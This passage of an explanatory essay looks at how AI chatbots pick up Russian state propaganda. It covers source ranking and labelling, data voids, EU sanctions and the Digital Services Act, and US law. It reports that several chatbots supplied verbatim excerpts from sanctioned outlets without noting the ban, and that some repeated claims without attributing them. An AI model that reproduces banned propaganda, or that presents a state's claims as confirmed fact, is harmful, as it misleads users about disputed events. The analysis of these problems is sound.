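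A chatbot that searched only a list of approved sources would exclude new copies of RT, but it would also miss many local newspapers, specialist sites and new outlets. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes how Ukrainian civil society groups publish "white lists" of reliable media, while government bodies list outlets with clear ties to the Kremlin.

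Ranking sources by reliability is a compromise, since less reliable pages remain available when nothing better exists. For the same reason, it does little in a data void, where all five search results may repeat the same false report and their order doesn't matter. The system would also need to detect when its sources give only one side's account, and either tell the user or decline to answer. Bing now shows no summary for the failed queries that NPR sent to Microsoft. This prevents those errors but leaves users to judge the search results themselves.

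### Naming the source

The Global Disinformation Index does not object to chatbots reading state media, or even sanctioned sites, if the answer includes the source's name and a note that no reputable outlet has confirmed the claim. Such labeling keeps the information available and adds only a few words. It would be a considerable change, since the assistants in the Latvian election audit rarely named Russian state outlets.

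A chatbot can only label a source it recognises. ISD found that some chatbots had trouble identifying state-affiliated content when other sites had republished it. A developer could look for copying by comparing retrieved pages with an archive of state media articles, much as Waight and colleagues did with training data. An answer based on a Pravda page could then name RIA Novosti as the original source. The comparison would also pick up newspapers that quote official statements at length, so a label should identify the copied passage rather than describe the whole newspaper as state media.

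It is unclear how much such labels would affect what people believe. The on-screen messages that weakened a manipulative chatbot's influence were easier to notice than a source's name. A general warning about bias would be easier to provide, but it can also make people less willing to accept accurate answers.

### Giving chatbots something better to find

Reliable reporting can fill a data void without anyone banning a source. To appear in search results, the reporting usually has to mention the false claim in the words people use to ask about it. This takes work, and a rebuttal can introduce the claim to people who had never heard of it. Fact-checkers also can't write an article about every false report that Russia has captured a village. They could concentrate on the claims people ask about if AI companies told them which ones those were.

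Many news publishers have good reason to block AI crawlers. A reader who is satisfied with a chatbot's answer may not visit the publisher's site, so the publisher gets no advertising income and no chance to sell a subscription. The Global Disinformation Index estimates that 60% of searches end without a click. An independent newspaper that let AI companies use its articles for free would lose income that a state broadcaster doesn't need. Yet crawler blocking is the most likely reason that independent public broadcasters have almost disappeared from public English-language web data.

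Licensing deals favour large publishers, but the gaps are often in local news and smaller languages. Letting in only the crawlers that fetch pages for search helps with breaking news but doesn't improve the training data.

Governments can fund free reporting in languages such as Russian, as the United States has long done through Voice of America and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. But this reporting would also be state-funded, so a filter based on a crude list of state media would exclude it.

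### Do EU sanctions apply to AI answers?

Since March 2022, EU law has prohibited "operators" from broadcasting any content from listed Russian outlets, or helping anyone else to broadcast it, by any means. The list began with RT and Sputnik. By July 2024 it also included RIA Novosti, *Izvestia* and several television channels, according to Science Feedback. In May 2024 the European Commission clarified that the ban also covers making this content available through search engines.

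In July 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted "operator" broadly. The case concerned three people in Germany suspected of posting RT videos four times on a free website funded by donations. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber)* (2026) holds that the term covers anyone directly or indirectly responsible for making the listed content available to the public, regardless of whether they earn money from it or how much they post. The Commission's guidance had limited the ban to commercial or professional activity, but the court ruled that this guidance was not binding.

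A company whose chatbot supplies RT articles seems to fit this definition at least as well as a blogger does. But the case was about a website, and there appears to be no ruling on a chatbot yet. An RT article that a chatbot reproduces word for word is clearly RT's content. It is less clear whether the ban covers a short summary, an answer that mentions RT's claim to rebut it, or a sentence a model learned in training.

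In June and August 2026, RSF tested how chatbots were handling the ban. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied headlines, links and verbatim excerpts from sanctioned outlets, and did not consistently mention the sanctions. Gemini and Mistral's chatbot supplied this material only after repeated requests. Only Meta AI refused. RSF concludes that compliance is technically possible. That is true for direct requests, but Meta AI might still fail to recognise an RT story on a Pravda site.

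The ban also leaves out many of the sources that audits have found. The July 2024 list omitted TASS, the Russian foreign ministry and Ruwiki, although assistants cited both the ministry and Ruwiki in the Latvian election audit. It also left out the Foundation to Battle Injustice, whose claims Demos used to test chatbots. The EU has sanctioned the foundation, as Nilsson-Julien notes, but not all sanctions restrict publication. Freezing an organisation's assets, for example, does not in itself prohibit anyone from quoting it.

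The ban has been difficult to enforce even on ordinary websites. An ISD study examined how available the sanctioned outlets still were three years after the ban began. Pablo Maristany de las Casas, who wrote the study, told AFP that the sanctions name outlets but do not list their web addresses, which makes blocking harder. A Commission spokesperson replied that providers were responsible for blocking the sites, including any new addresses. AI companies would have to do the same and also find copies of the articles on other sites.

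Banning outlets can bring retaliation too. JURIST's *Russia threatens retaliation over blocking of state media Telegram channels across EU* (2024) reports that after the EU banned four more outlets in May 2024, Russia blocked 81 European media sites, including those of *Le Monde* and Agence France-Presse. The blocks left people in Russia with fewer independent sources.

### What other EU laws require

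The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, imposes extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission applied these duties to ChatGPT by designating it a "very large online search engine". It is the first AI chatbot to receive the designation, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

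Under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public security. It must also pay for a yearly outside audit and give approved researchers access to data. The deadline is the end of December 2026, according to *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026). Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide revenue. ChatGPT's designation under the Act is not a finding of wrongdoing. Reporters Without Borders (RSF) wants the European Commission to investigate whether ChatGPT is breaching its duties on disinformation, and to start proceedings against the other chatbots.

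Under the duty to reduce risks, OpenAI will propose its own measures, and the auditors and the Commission will judge them. The duty does not ban propaganda. This approach allows a proportionate response, but OpenAI could also do very little, or block anything controversial to be safe. Researchers' access to data may prove more useful, because it could let them find out how many people ask about a planted story, the largest unknown in estimating the effect on beliefs.

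The DSA's extra duties depend on a service's size, so they may not apply to the services where the problem is worst. In the Latvian election audit, Gemini cited hostile-state sources in its Russian-language answers more than three times as often as OpenAI's search product did.

The EU's AI Act offers less protection against propaganda. Its rules for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025, require developers to respect publishers' copyright opt-outs and to disclose information about their training data. The disclosures may help outsiders find out whether a model was trained on state media, but the rules don't require developers to remove it. The Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to be protected against data poisoning, but a general chatbot doesn't normally count as high-risk.

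Tilde's researchers say the law requires removing sanctioned sites from training data. This is doubtful, because the sanctions prohibit broadcasting, and training a model on an article does not make the article public unless the model repeats it. Even if they are right about the sites, the law does not require their topic filter, which also removes lawful text.

### American law and company policies

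The United States is unlikely to ban foreign propaganda as the EU has. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the recipient asked for it. The country relies more on disclosure, but the notices that FARA requires on Clock Tower X's websites did not always reach chatbot users. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which exposed foreign influence operations, closed in December 2024 after Congress let its authority expire.

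AI companies therefore make most decisions about sources, and they reveal little about these decisions. Lasi.lv reports three companies' replies to the Demos study. OpenAI said it had teams working to limit low-credibility sources and covert influence operations. Anthropic also mentioned a team for foreign influence operations, and Mistral said it was investing in ways to detect and prevent disinformation. As reported, none of the companies named a blocked source in its reply or explained how an outlet could challenge a decision.

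### Who decides what counts as propaganda?

Few people outside Russia would object to calling RT state propaganda, but Al Jazeera is a harder case. FDD and the State Media Monitor database put it in a different category from the BBC, although both broadcasters receive public money. The difference depends on who controls the editorial line, which is much harder to observe than funding.

A single rating for Al Jazeera would also be misleading, because the outlet can be a valuable source on events in Gaza and a poor one on Qatar's government. If a developer excluded every outlet rated as controlled, chatbots would lose some of the most detailed reporting on the war. Rating an outlet separately for each subject would be fairer, but it would require many more judgements, each of which people could dispute.

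Developers could use governments' lists instead of making these judgements themselves, but governments have interests too. Israel shut down Al Jazeera's operations in the country on security grounds in May 2024, while fighting the war that the network was covering. A developer who followed Israel's decision would let one side in a war choose which reporting people see.

Another problem is that an outlet's independence can change. In March 2025 President Trump ordered deep cuts to the US Agency for Global Media, and the agency put most of Voice of America's staff on leave. State Media Monitor reclassified the agency as controlled that year. Li and colleagues applied the new rating to older articles, which was a reasonable simplification for counting pages, but a training filter that did the same would discard years of Voice of America journalism because of what happened later. Ratings therefore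 need dates, and a chatbot that retrieves an old article should use the rating from when the article was published.

Private companies can also get labels wrong. In April 2023 Twitter gave NPR the same "state-affiliated" label as RT and Xinhua, although NPR received less than 1% of its budget directly from federal sources. NPR stopped posting. Twitter changed the label and later removed such labels from every outlet, so readers also lost the accurate ones on RT and Xinhua.

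Organisations that rate news sites, such as NewsGuard, can have their own commercial interests. It would help if anyone who keeps a list of outlets published their criteria and evidence and let outlets appeal. Labels that state facts, such as who funds an outlet or appoints its editors, are easier to check than a verdict that it publishes propaganda.

Blocking a site is easiest to defend when it only copies other people's material. The Pravda sites do no reporting, so if they are blocked, almost all their material is still available from the original sources. Blocking those sources is a more serious step.

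### What if the user wants the government's position?

Some users have a legitimate need to see what Russia's government and state media have published. They may be asking how Russia justifies the war, checking a claim for a news story, or have relatives who watch Russian television. RSF's requests for reviews of the Russian press were of this kind. A refusal may comply with the sanctions, but it does not help these users.

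Excluding state media can also make it harder to correct a false claim. Claude needed to read Russian state media to be able to warn that all the reports of Volnoye's capture came from those outlets. If they had been blocked, it might have found the claim on a republishing site and had no way to tell who first made it.

A sensible rule would let chatbots use state media as evidence of what a government claims, but not as sufficient evidence that the claim is true. The sentence "Russia's defence ministry says it captured Volnoye" can be accurate even if Russia never captured the village. The chatbot would have to attribute the claim to the ministry throughout its answer, which Mistral often failed to do.

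EU law makes this rule harder to apply because the ban covers "any content" from listed outlets, and the wording of the main prohibition makes no exception for content quoted with attribution. The Russian foreign ministry was not on the July 2024 list, so unless the EU has added it since, a chatbot in Europe could quote a statement from the ministry's own website, even if it could not reproduce RT's article about it.
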